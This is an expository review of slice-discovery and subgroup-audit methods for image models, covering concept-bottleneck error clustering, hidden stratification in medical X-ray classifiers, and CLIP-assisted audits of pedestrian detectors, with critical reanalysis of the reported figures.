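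The second step clusters the misclassified images by the encoder's confidence in the selected concepts. The objective also favors clusters whose members share the same true and predicted concepts, so each cluster tends to contain one kind of concept mistake. To describe a cluster, CB-SLICE overwrites each concept again and measures how much this changes an image's membership. The concepts with the largest effect become the keywords, and each keyword shows what the encoder predicted and whether that prediction was right.

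Describing a weak group in words can help separate two kinds of failure. Konforti and colleagues trained a model to add two handwritten digits, using data in which 90% of the "1, 1" pairs were red. On "1, 1" pairs that were not red, the encoder read both digits correctly, but the label predictor gave the wrong sum because it had rarely seen that combination. In another cluster, the encoder misread a 3 on the right as a 2. The first failure calls for more examples of the rare combination, and the second for more varied examples of the digit 3.

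### Recovering known biases

Researchers have tested many of these methods on Waterbirds and CelebA, whose biases are well known. Zhang and colleagues collected the following precision-at-10 values, mostly from the original papers. They created a 95% correlation between classes and contexts such as grass or dim light in the third dataset, NICO++.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
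| Failure directions | 90% | 70% | 19% |
| Domino | 100% | 90% | 27% |
| Bias-to-Text | 92% | 64% | not tested |
| FACTS | 100% | 90% | 62% |
| LADDER | 86% | 85% | 54% |
| GH-ESD | 100% | 100% | 69% |

Waterbirds no longer separates the best methods. GH-ESD's prompts also included hints about the datasets. The Waterbirds prompt described how the dataset's creators had cut out birds and moved them onto different backgrounds, and the NICO++ prompt listed all six contexts. A developer looking for an unknown weakness could not give such hints.

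Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with several older methods. The next table shows their results for concept bottleneck models whose two stages were trained together. Homogeneity is the share of all examples in a discovered slice that belong to the known weak group, whereas precision at 10 is based on only the top 10 examples.

| Precision at 10 / homogeneity | Domino | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
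|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62% / 24% | 25% / 25% | 83% / 76% |
| CelebA | 64% / 53% | 40% / 39% | 84% / 66% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 86% / 40% | 50% / 44% | 91% / 86% |
| Sums of digits | 41% / 2% | 50% / 56% | 100% / 95% |

Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that part of CB-SLICE's lead comes from clustering only misclassified images. In MetaShift, the weak groups are cats outdoors and dogs indoors. The reported accuracies imply that the model misclassified about 41 cats, 31 of them outdoors, and 42 dogs, 29 of them indoors. Sorting the errors into cats and dogs would therefore give an average homogeneity of about 72%, compared with 86% for CB-SLICE and 40% for Domino. Because a CB-SLICE slice contains only errors, its error rate also can't be calculated until an analyst finds the correctly classified images that fit its keywords.

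The two tables show that a score on Waterbirds or CelebA means little without details of the setup. Domino's precision on Waterbirds is 100% in the first table but 62% in the second, and it was 53% when Konforti and colleagues used an ordinary network. They resampled the validation data to keep the bias of the training data, which left only 44 waterbirds on land among 3,696 images. For CelebA, they had the model predict a person's sex instead of blond hair.

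### New findings

The evidence for previously unknown weaknesses consists mostly of examples. Kim and colleagues applied Bias-to-Text to photographs of household objects from countries with different incomes, and found the keyword "cave" for wardrobes that the model failed to recognize. Many of these wardrobes stood in dark rooms in low-income countries. In ImageNet, they found that the model often mistook ants for bees when the picture included a flower. The model was CLIP, which also scored the keywords, so the check on the keywords was not independent of the model being tested.

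Some of the keywords pointed to labeling errors in the data. Images with the label "fly" and the keyword "bee" actually showed bees, so the model had correctly classified mislabeled images. Adding more such images to fix the model would address a weakness that doesn't exist.

CB-SLICE also returned clusters that matched no known group. Konforti and colleagues judged these only by looking at examples, since there was no correct answer to score them against. Neither they nor Kim and colleagues report collecting new images to test whether the newly found weaknesses persist.

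### Do the words give the cause?

Konforti and colleagues warn that a description from an outside model, which has no connection to the tested model's decision, may be wrong about the cause and may carry the outside model's own biases. For one group of misclassified women in CelebA, Bias-to-Text produced the keyword "native" and Domino produced "man". In a milder example, Kim and colleagues found the keyword "window" for images with artificial frost. The images look as if taken through a frozen window, but the frost is what disrupts the classifier.

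CB-SLICE has an advantage here because its label predictor takes only the concepts as input. Konforti and colleagues use it to explain why a model misclassified some landbirds on water as waterbirds. The model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone did not determine its predictions. In the misclassified group, the encoder had wrongly predicted "medium size", and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds.

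But this explanation covers only what happens after the encoder has processed the image. Medium-sized birds and water often occur together in the training data, so the encoder may have learned to infer the size from the water. In that case, the background would be the cause after all, and an outside model that answered "ocean" would be closer to the truth. Showing the encoder the same bird in front of a forest would help test whether it infers size from the background.

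The argument also depends on the list of concepts. If "glare" is missing from the list, CB-SLICE attributes errors caused by glare to other concepts, just as a search of a table reports the nearest recorded attribute. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well when the concepts are incomplete or their labels are noisy. Their comparison of explanations also uses selected examples, and they ran Bias-to-Text and Domino on clusters that CB-SLICE had formed.

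Finally, the explanation applies to the concept bottleneck model, which may fail differently from the model the developer wants to use. In MetaShift, an ordinary network recognised 68% of the cats outdoors, while the jointly trained bottleneck model recognised 38%. Developers can add a concept bottleneck to an existing network, but the predictions would still come from the added concept stage, so they would need to check whether the original network fails on the same images.

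## Audits of medical imaging models

A diagnosis such as "lung cancer" covers solid and partly solid tumours, some in the middle of the lung and some near its edge, but a dataset may give them all the same label. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) measured the effects of this hidden stratification in three collections of X-rays. They point out that serious diseases are usually less common than mild ones, so the patients most at risk may have the least effect on a model's average performance.

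### Hidden stratification in three sets of X-rays

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used three methods to find groups of images on which a model performs poorly. In schema completion, an expert decides in advance which subclasses matter and labels the test images accordingly. A professional body could agree on a list of subclasses, but an audit based on the list would miss any subclass it omits, and a new treatment can make the list out of date. In error auditing, an expert looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern. This takes less labelling, but the expert may overlook a rare group. In algorithmic measurement, a clustering program groups the images, but people still have to work out what the clusters contain.

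The first audit used schema completion on hip X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. The model tested had an AUROC of 0.994, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing would give 0.5. The model's sensitivity, the share of real cases it detects, was 98.1% on 643 fractures, but 91.1% for fractures through the neck of the thigh bone and 90.0% for subtle fractures. There were 38 subtle fractures, of which the model missed about four, so the 95% confidence interval for that sensitivity runs from roughly 76% to 96%. The weakness on subtle fractures is probably real, but the gap from overall sensitivity could be from about 2 to 22 percentage points.

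The second collection, MURA, contains X-rays of bones and joints that are labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". A model trained on these labels had an AUROC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Degenerative disease was the most common of the three subclasses that a radiologist had labelled, so rarity can't explain the low figure. The more likely reasons are that its signs are subtle and its labels are poor. According to the radiologist's review, MURA's labels marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal, compared with 92% of the fractures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave minor findings out of their reports.

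The best-known result came from error auditing. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a model trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the model had missed were on X-rays without a chest drain. A radiologist then labelled the test set for drains so that the model's performance on X-rays with and without them could be compared.

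| Collapsed lungs in CXR14 | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of test cases | 80% | 20% |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 60% |

The overall AUROC was 0.87, but the model did much worse on patients without a drain, who had yet to be treated. The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, somewhat exaggerates the difference. Most patients with a drain have a collapsed lung, so alarms for them would be correct more often even if the model ignored the drain. AUROC doesn't depend on how common the disease is, and it was 17 points lower for patients without a drain than for those with one.

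Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could have found these groups. They ran k-means clustering on the model's internal representation of the images in each class, using two to five clusters, and compared clusters with high and low error rates. On CXR14, drains appeared in 17% of images in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster. On MURA, the method failed to separate the groups. Metal hardware appeared in 29% of images in one cluster and 26% in the other, and degenerative disease in 12% and 8%.

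Oakden-Rayner and colleagues conclude that weak subclasses tend to have low prevalence, poor labels, subtle signs or a spurious correlate such as the drain. Their examples don't separate these factors well, since degenerative disease has both poor labels and subtle signs. They report performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

### Why a model did better for one sex

An audit can also start from a known performance gap and look for its cause. Several studies had found that chest X-ray models perform differently for men and women, even when the training data contain equal numbers of both. Researchers had tested and rejected breast shadows as an explanation. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) used slice discovery to look for another explanation.

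The method clusters the model's representation separately for patients with and without the disease. It ranks the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the true label (1 or 0). Because a small cluster can score badly by chance, the method resamples each cluster many times and picks the one whose score is poor even at the favourable end of the resulting range.

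For collapsed lungs, the best and worst clusters differed in how many X-rays showed a drain. Olesen and colleagues write that the worst cluster of true cases had more drains than average. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the model relied on drains, and may be a mistake. Their direct check was clearer and found that the model predicted a collapsed lung with more confidence when a drain was present, in both datasets and both sexes, whether or not the lung had collapsed.

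In CheXpert, one of the datasets, about half of the men and half of the women with a collapsed lung had a drain. Among patients without a collapsed lung, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had one. A classifier that looked only for drains would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women, despite applying the same rule to every X-ray. When Olesen and colleagues tested the real model on patients with the natural mix of drains, the difference in performance between the sexes was significant (p < 0.001). When they equalized the proportion of drains between the sexes, the difference was not significant (p > 0.1).

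This is stronger evidence than a list of weak clusters, because changing the mix of drains changed the gap. It does not prove that drains explain the whole gap, because other illnesses also differed between the clusters. Some of the drain labels also came from non-experts, and the labelling process excluded images on which the labellers disagreed. Estimates of how common drains are in CXR14 also vary. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found them in 80% of collapsed lung cases in their test set, while the labels that Olesen and colleagues used give 49.5% for men and 42.8% for women.

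The same method suggested a new shortcut for atelectasis, in which part of a lung fails to expand. The researchers labelled 100 images from each of four clusters for the cables of a heart monitor:

| Share of images with cables | Worst cluster | Best cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with atelectasis | 50% | 99% |
| Patients without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |

One would expect this pattern if the model used cables as a sign of disease. Olesen and colleagues do not report a test in which cables were equally common for men and women, so the link between cables and the gap between the sexes remains a hypothesis.

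Overlapping attributes also complicate audits of mammogram models. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined race, age, breast density and imaging features together instead of one at a time. After adjusting for the other attributes, architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, still raised the risk of a missed abnormality. Race and density were not significantly associated with misses, though density affected false alarms.

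### Groups that follow the model's predictions

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues tested whether slice discovery finds larger performance gaps than grouping patients by recorded attributes does. They used a simplified version of Domino that leaves out the correct labels, so a hospital could run it on new, unlabelled patients. They fitted 15 groups on one set of images and measured accuracy on another.

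The first model detected enlarged hearts in CheXpert X-rays. Its accuracy was around 90% on most groups but below 60% on some, and splitting the images by recorded attributes did not reveal any accuracy that low. The groups did not correspond to sex, age or ethnicity. The second model classified skin lesions as malignant or benign, and its accuracy was 5% on one group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions. The skin lesion groups corresponded fairly well to colour and size, but sorting by colour or size alone did not reveal the failures.

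The 5% accuracy mostly reflects false alarms rather than missed cancers. Only 17 of the 738 lesions were malignant, so a model that called every lesion malignant would be 2.3% accurate. To score 5%, the model must have called nearly all of them malignant, wrongly in about 700 cases. These errors could lead to many unnecessary referrals and biopsies.

A larger study by the same group, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, has enough detail to show that something similar happened with the X-rays. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 discovered groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded attributes. After a Bonferroni correction, 11 of the 15 groups differed significantly in accuracy from the rest of the data. These are three of them:

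| Group and its description | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5: positive predictions | 61% ± 3 | 98% ± 1 | 2% ± 1 |
| A10: positive predictions, front-facing view, pacemaker, Pacific Islander | 76% ± 6 | 77% ± 9 | 76% ± 7 |
| A0: high body mass index, male | 89% ± 3 | 10% ± 10 | 95% ± 2 |

Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom the model correctly clears. In group A5, the model called almost everyone positive, so its accuracy is roughly the share of the group with an enlarged heart. This is largely because the method clusters partly by prediction, so it can collect many positive predictions in one group, where every healthy patient is a false alarm. A tester could get nearly the same result by listing the model's positive predictions and checking how many are right.

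The same effect can make sensitivity look very low in groups where most predictions are negative. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending patients like those in A0, men with a high body mass index, for manual review because the model detected only 10% of their enlarged hearts. But sensitivity was 47% across all test images of morbidly obese patients and 48% for all men, compared with 47% for the full dataset. In a rerun with BiomedCLIP, an embedding trained on medical images, they described a group with 17% sensitivity as "older patients", though sensitivity for everyone over 60 was 45%. These descriptions therefore cover many patients for whom the model is no worse than usual. Nobody has yet checked the description of A0 by measuring the model's sensitivity for obese men as a group.

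Some groups had no name, such as A6, which matched no recorded attribute strongly. A1 and A13 had similar profiles but differed by six points in accuracy. The clearest associations were with how the hospital took the X-ray, including the direction of the beam, which was already recorded. The heart looks larger than it is when the beam passes from front to back, and the model's sensitivity was 46% on these images, compared with 59% on back-to-front images. A hospital can respond by taking another image with the beam passing from back to front.

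### Estimates from small groups

A group can be large enough to measure one error rate but much too small to measure another. For the skin group, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 4% to 7%, based on 738 lesions. Sensitivity would be based on only the 17 cancers. If the model had detected 14 of them, or 82%, the 95% interval would run from 59% to 94%. These calculations assume independent images, so the true uncertainty is greater if one patient contributes several lesions.

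The sensitivity estimates for the X-ray groups are also imprecise. A4 and A14 both consist of patients with support devices such as tubes, but sensitivity is 39% in A4 and 15% in A14. Bissoto and colleagues take this difference as a sign of an unrecorded factor. But the interval for A4 extends 18 points on either side of the estimate, so the real difference could be much smaller. In both of their studies, Bissoto and colleagues measured the groups on separate test images, but that doesn't make up for a lack of sick patients in a group.

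Pacemakers are a promising explanation for A10, since the researchers saw them consistently in its images, but only 200 test images had pacemaker labels. Bissoto and colleagues retrained the model with a method that puts more weight on the worst-performing group, using membership of A10 in place of those labels. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on the labelled pacemaker cases. With 200 images, the standard error of either figure is at least three points, so the improvement is only suggestive.

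### Reports, missing records and segmentation

Radiology reports and image records can supply information that an image embedding misses. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, added both to Domino and tested the result on planted weaknesses in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays with reports. In the first test, support devices were correlated with the absence of a collapsed lung. In the second, only 2% of the training images with enlarged hearts were side views. In the third, 30% of the positive labels on frontal views were wrong. They repeated each test 100 times, with 1,000 training images and 300 test images. These are the average values for precision at 10:

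| Information used for clustering | Correlation | Rare view | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 56.7% | 62.1% | 66.7% |
| Image and report | 56.5% | 69.6% | 64.9% |
| Image and metadata | 63.8% | 76.1% | 68.7% |
| Report and metadata | 55.1% | 85.2% | 74.4% |
| Metadata | 53.8% | 90.9% | 36.4% |
| No clustering (all errors) | 47.2% | 30.1% | 67.2% |

Metadata alone did best on the rare view because the metadata include the view, so finding this slice is close to searching a table. With noisy labels, clustering by image was no better than taking all the errors together, and more than half of the runs with metadata alone produced no valid slice. Each run could return up to five slices, and Liu and colleagues counted only the best one, as in the Domino benchmark.

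The words the method extracted were more useful than some of these scores suggest. For the correlation, it consistently returned terms such as "tube" and "line". For the noisy labels, it returned "portable", which refers to X-rays taken with a mobile machine. An analyst would need some medical knowledge to recognize that this word indicates the frontal view.

Many hospitals and manufacturers lack the metadata for such an audit. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* calls evaluation on subsets an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. Yet according to a review cited by Bissoto and colleagues, age groups are reported for fewer than 19% of the medical AI devices the agency has approved, and race or ethnicity for fewer than 4%.

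In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap with CAPRA, a system that predicts attributes such as age, sex and image quality from the image itself. It corrects the predicted probabilities using a small set of images with real metadata. The resulting groups agreed with the true values of the most important attribute 83.3% of the time on retinal photographs, 81.7% on skin lesions and 70.5% on chest X-rays. ExMap, a method that clusters heatmaps of a model's attention, did better on the chest X-rays, at 84.2%.

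Agreement of this kind is not enough for an accurate audit. Li and colleagues also computed the performance gap between groups, in percentage points, for each way of forming them:

| Source of the groups | Retina | Skin | Chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| True metadata | 4.9 | 33.4 | 6.3 |
| CAPRA | 19.0 | 10.8 | 22.5 |
| ExMap | 36.3 | 51.4 | 63.1 |

CAPRA came closer to the true gap than ExMap on retinal and chest images, but still overstated it about fourfold on both. On skin images, it understated the gap by two thirds. A hospital could use the predicted attributes to decide which real attributes to collect, but should not report the estimated gaps as measurements. Li and colleagues warn against treating the predictions as recovered metadata. They also used the predicted groups to retrain models with five existing methods on three datasets, and accuracy on the worst group rose in 14 of 15 comparisons.

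All of these studies concern classification. Weng, Petersen and colleagues (*SEG4SEG*, 2026) adapted slice discovery to segmentation, in which a model outlines an organ or a tumour. An outline can be slightly or badly wrong, so a search has to work with degrees of error. They categorised possible sources of systematic error, then tested the methods on four controlled failure types and two real-world cases against explicit success criteria. They report that the adapted methods can identify systematic errors. The controlled cases have the usual limits of planted weaknesses, and two real cases are too few to show how often the methods would work in a hospital.

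### Can a network hide its own weaknesses?

Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue that any method that clusters embeddings can miss some causes of error. During training, a network learns to ignore differences that don't matter for the diagnosis, such as image sharpness or sensor noise. If such a difference causes errors anyway, the embedding may have suppressed it, in which case clustering the embedding won't reveal it.

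Their alternative ignores what an image shows and looks at its signal. A Fourier transform F breaks an image down into waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine detail. For each distance r from the centre of the transform, which corresponds to a level of detail, the method averages the strength of the waves:

P(r) = average of |F(u, v)| over all frequencies (u, v) at distance r.

A blurred image has little strength at large r. Two images count as similar if their profiles P are highly correlated, so differences in overall brightness or contrast do not affect similarity.

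Halimi and colleagues trained models on CheXpert and tested them on X-rays from three other collections. AUROC varied more between spectral clusters than between random clusters of the same size and mix of labels, sometimes almost twice as much. This is good evidence that the spectrum carries information about errors. They then pooled all clusters with fewer than ten images into an outlier group. Its AUROC was lower than the overall value in seven of nine comparisons and higher in two, with differences ranging from −0.209 to +0.043.

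The most striking example is fluid around the lungs in CXR14, where the worst slice had an AUROC of 0.645, compared with 0.835 overall and at least 0.824 for every group by age, sex or view. This result is hard to interpret because it matches the AUROC of the pooled outliers. Those images have unusual spectra, but not necessarily of the same kind, so they may have no single condition in common. The estimate could also be imprecise if the pool is small. With 20 patients with fluid and 20 without, for example, the AUROC could easily be off by 0.13 in either direction.

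The objection is partly right. A network's final layer receives only the network's internal representation, so an acquisition difference that left no trace there could not affect the prediction. But the representation may show the effect of the difference without making the difference itself identifiable. For example, if sensor noise causes the network to classify a diseased lung as healthy, the representation may place that image among those of healthy lungs, and a clustering algorithm could not then separate the noisy images from the rest. An outside embedding such as CLIP does not discard the same information as the tested model, though it may also discard fine noise.

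Existing audits contradict the broad version of the claim. Olesen and colleagues clustered the tested model's own representation and found drains and cables. Bissoto and colleagues used embeddings from outside the tested model in both studies of enlarged hearts. In the later study, the groups were associated more strongly with acquisition factors than with patient characteristics. But tubes, cables and camera angles are large, visible differences, so these results provide little evidence about blur or sensor noise, the cases Halimi and colleagues have in mind.

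Halimi and colleagues support their objection with earlier theoretical work, but did not cluster embeddings of the same images for comparison. They did compare their outlier group, though not their clusters, with the groups found by two methods for detecting unusual images. The average AUROC difference was 0.103 for their group and 0.077 and 0.053 for the other two. Settling the question would require adding known amounts of blur or noise to X-rays and checking whether spectral clustering recovers the affected images when clustering by embedding does not.

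### From error rates to harm

An audit of stored images can show that a model misses more disease in one group than in another, but whether this harms patients depends on what the model is used for and who else looks at the images. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider the MURA result clinically unimportant, even though the gap was large, because degenerative joint disease is rarely urgent or unexpected. They consider the chest-drain result far more worrying. If a hospital used such a model to decide which X-rays a doctor reads first, a patient with an untreated collapsed lung could be left waiting, though the miss might make no difference if a doctor read every X-ray promptly anyway.

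The stored data can also differ from ordinary practice. *Artificial Intelligence Software for Diabetic Eye Screening* reports impossible values and missing entries in the metadata of its test set, which came from an established screening programme. The disease was present in 48.8% of the cases, far more than in the real population. At that prevalence, about 90% of the alarms from a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would be correct, but only 32% would be correct in a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease.

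For these reasons, the eye-screening study calls for prospective studies, which follow new patients as the software is used, and mentions two that were under way. In the chest-drain case, such a study would need to record how often doctors relied on the model for patients without a drain, how many of its missed diagnoses they caught, and how long patients waited when their treatment was delayed.

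## Attribute studies of pedestrian detectors

In *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016), Zhang, Benenson and colleagues sorted by hand the errors of Checkerboards, then one of the best detectors on a benchmark of street video from Los Angeles. They set it to give one false alarm in every ten images and grouped its 402 false alarms and 148 misses by appearance. Small and partly hidden people were common among the misses, as were cyclists and people seen from the side. Small figures are often blurred or badly exposed, so the researchers checked whether image quality was the problem. They found no relation between detection scores and contrast or blur, and concluded that the detector missed small figures because they contained too few pixels.

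A driving simulator can supply such measurements without hand labelling, because the software that draws a scene has data on every pedestrian's distance, size and occlusion (how much of the person is hidden). Gannamaneni and colleagues cite two 2021 studies as evidence that distance is strongly linked to a detector's performance.

This link can keep an automatic search from showing other weaknesses. A person twice as far from the camera covers about a quarter of the pixels. Suppose a detector misses 6% of 10,000 pedestrians overall but 40% of the smallest tenth, whatever their sex or clothing. With α = 0.95, SliceLine gives "smallest tenth" a score of 4.93. If half of these people are men, "smallest tenth and male" and "smallest tenth and female" both score 4.43, as does any other rule that halves the group. A slice of 400 people with a miss rate of 30% scores only 2.60, so the top of the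 list may contain only variations on small pedestrians.

### The Systematic Weakness Detector

Gannamaneni and colleagues built the Systematic Weakness Detector (SWD) for images that lack useful metadata. The tester first lists attributes from the operational design domain. For pedestrians, the team used sex, age (young or adult), skin colour, clothing colour and blurriness, drawing on a published scheme for describing road users. They added "construction worker" for railway images, and took size and, where available, occlusion from the datasets' annotations.

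SWD cuts each pedestrian out of the image and pads the crop to a square, which preserves the person's proportions. For each attribute, CLIP picks the description that best fits the crop, such as "young" or "adult". A pedestrian counts as missed if the model's output overlaps too little with the correct box or outline. SliceLine then searches for slices defined by one or two attribute values, normally keeping only those whose error rate is at least 1.5 times the overall rate. SWD runs this search once with the observed error rates and once with rates corrected for CLIP's mistakes, then merges the two lists of slices.

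### Correcting for wrong labels

Let s be the true miss rate in a group and t the true miss rate for everyone else. The tester can't observe either directly, but can measure a, the miss rate among people CLIP places in the group, and b, the miss rate among people CLIP places outside it. Let p be the share of CLIP's "in the group" labels that are right, and q the share of its "outside" labels that are right.

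If CLIP's mistakes are independent of the detector's, the detector misses people with wrong labels at the rate of the group they really belong to. Then

a = ps + (1 − p)t

b = (1 − q)s + qt

Multiplying the first equation by q and the second by 1 − p, then subtracting, removes t and leaves

s = [qa − (1 − p)b] / (p + q − 1).

In the earlier example, CLIP labelled 400 pedestrians as dark-clothed at dusk but was right about only 240, so p = 0.6. The other 160 pedestrians who were dark-clothed at dusk are among the remaining 9,600 people, so q = 9,440/9,600, or about 0.983. The detector misses 20% of the people with the label and 5.42% of those without it. The corrected miss rate is (0.983 × 0.20 − 0.4 × 0.0542)/0.583, or 30%, which matches the group's true rate.

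Subtracting b from a gives (p + q − 1)(s − t), so the correction multiplies the observed difference by 1/(p + q − 1), here about 1.7. When p + q = 1, the group is equally common among people with and without the label, so the label carries no information about the group and the formula divides by zero. SWD discards slices for which p + q − 1 is close to zero.

Small mistakes in p and q have large effects just above zero. Gannamaneni and colleagues estimate these values by having people check 60 examples per attribute. If the true precision is 0.6, the standard error is about six percentage points. In the example, the corrected miss rate would have been 35% if the check had given p = 0.5, and 26% if it had given p = 0.7.

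The correction can also fail when the labels are fairly good. Suppose the detector misses 20% of the 240 people whom CLIP labelled correctly but 45% of the 160 whom CLIP overlooked, because both models do worse on the dimmest figures. The true rate in the group is still 30%, but the observed rate falls to 14%, and the formula raises it to only 19.7%. Gannamaneni and colleagues derive extra terms that would remove this error. SWD leaves them out because they require knowing how the detector's miss rate differs between people with right and wrong labels, which would take a great deal of human labelling.

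For rules with two conditions, SWD multiplies the precisions of the two labels instead of checking the combination. This again assumes independence, but CLIP could easily get both labels wrong when a figure is dim or distant.

### Tests with known attributes

Gannamaneni and colleagues first tried the method on an artificial table with 200,000 rows and nine yes/no attributes. About 30 of the table's 162 slices were weak. When the labels were accurate, the search found essentially all of the weak slices with or without the correction. When the labels were poor, the merged list included many more of the weak slices than the uncorrected search found, with slightly lower precision. However, the researchers generated the label errors at random, so the independence assumption held by design.

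CelebA gave them a harder test with real images. They used a general image classifier, which recognised a person in 94.4% of the photographs, and compared CLIP's labels with the dataset's own. The main weakness was hats. When a person wore one, the classifier often chose "artifact" instead of "person". These are four of SWD's seven highest-ranked slices:

| Slice | Observed error | Corrected error | True error |
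|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Hat, no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |
| Hat, not smiling | 36% | 60% | 45% |
| Hat, young | 34% | 54% | 50% |

Across all seven slices, the correction reduced the average gap between the estimated and true rates from about 16 points to about 10. It overshot in six cases, which Gannamaneni and colleagues consider the safer direction. The seven slices included the six that a search with perfect labels ranked highest. Without the correction, the top slice was "hat and pale skin", but CLIP recognises pale skin poorly, and SWD's check on the denominator removed that slice. All seven slices involve a hat, so they are variants of the same weakness.

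The comparison with methods that cluster embeddings was less even-handed. Domino's top slice contained 11,726 images and 64% of all the classifier's misses. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that such a slice is too generic to act on, because one condition is unlikely to explain most failures. The top slices from Domino, Spotlight and the failure-direction method all overlapped little with the five weakest slices in CelebA's metadata, although the failure-direction slice came with the helpful description "a photo of a person wearing a hat".

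But this standard consists of slices defined by the same attributes that SWD searches. Domino's descriptions of its top slice mentioned vocalists and bands, and the classifier's training labels sometimes name an object a person is holding instead of the person. The classifier could therefore have a real weakness on images of performers with instruments or microphones, which SWD's nine attributes cannot describe.

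### Results on roads and railways

Gannamaneni and colleagues then tested the detector Faster R-CNN and the segmentation models SETR and Panoptic-FCN. The table shows the worst of the top five slices for each model.

| Model and dataset | Overall error | Worst slice | Share of pedestrians | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100k (roads) | 5.7% | occluded, not blurry | 14.2% | 22.1% |
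| SETR, Cityscapes (roads) | 1.5% | adult, dark skin | 9.2% | 10.5% |
| Panoptic-FCN, RailSem19 (railways) | 64.4% | young, dark skin | 8.1% | 100% |

For Faster R-CNN, the gap is about 16 points. How far to trust it depends on the labels. People who checked them found the following shares correct:

| CLIP's label | BDD100k | Cityscapes | RailSem19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 95% | 99% | 97% |
| Young | 69% | 56% | 42% |
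| Female | 84% | 97% | 85% |
| Dark clothing | 76% | 65% | 82% |
| Dark skin | 82% | 55% | 56% |
| Blurry | 71% | 63% | 87% |
| Not blurry | 48% | 95% | 84% |

All five of the top BDD100k slices include "not blurry", a label that was wrong more often than right. The correction divides the observed difference by 0.48 + 0.71 − 1 = 0.19, which multiplies it by about five. With 60 checks per label, the 95% interval for this denominator runs from about 0.02 to 0.36, and near the lower end SWD would have discarded all five slices. Sharp figures are also unlikely to be harder to detect than blurred ones. Occlusion is a more believable part of the rule, since the dataset records it directly and Zhang and colleagues had found the same difficulty by hand.

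On Cityscapes, all five slices include "dark skin", although nearly half of the people with that label did not have dark skin. Gannamaneni and colleagues note that many of these scenes are rather grey. CLIP may therefore have given the label to people in shadow, who are also harder for a segmentation model to outline. In that case the independence assumption fails, and the weakness might be better described as poor light. The railway result shows more directly that the correction can go wrong. The reported gap between the error for young, dark-skinned people and the overall error of 64.4% is 46 points, which implies a corrected error of 110%, so the 100% in the table is apparently a cap.

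These datasets have no true labels for most of the attributes, so nobody can check the corrected rates as they could on CelebA. There is also less evidence than the number of images suggests. After filtering, the BDD100k test contained about 2,240 pedestrians, of whom Faster R-CNN missed roughly 130. The slices are worth testing further, but confirming their names and exact rates requires better labels. Gannamaneni and colleagues also acknowledge that correlation may be mistaken for causation, and point to a study with counterfactual images as a possible remedy.

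### Audits with human labels

Other researchers have started from a few attributes and had people label them. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on four sets of street images. Two annotators worked independently and a third person settled disagreements. This process produced 20,115 labels for age and 16,070 for sex. For skin tone, the researchers used 3,513 labels, all from BDD100k. The table gives average miss rates.

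| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Light skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Dark skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The 20-point age gap is the most reliable result. It was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandão (2019) had already found higher miss rates for children with all 24 older detectors he tested.

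Size probably explains much of the gap. Li and colleagues show that both children and missed pedestrians tend to have small bounding boxes, but they do not compare children with adults of the same height in pixels. That comparison would help engineers find the cause. The gap would be just as dangerous if size explained all of it, because a child appears smaller than an adult at the same distance.

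At night, all eight detectors missed more women than men, and the difference was significant for six of the detectors. By day, it was close to zero. Brandão found no significant difference between the sexes.

Rain raised the miss rates of every group. Three detectors had a significant age gap in dry weather but not in rain. The small sample of children in rain is a more likely explanation than fairer detection, although Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce bias. The average age gap was almost the same in rain (21.6 points) as in dry weather (21.3), and every reported miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, as one would expect from a sample of about 20 children.

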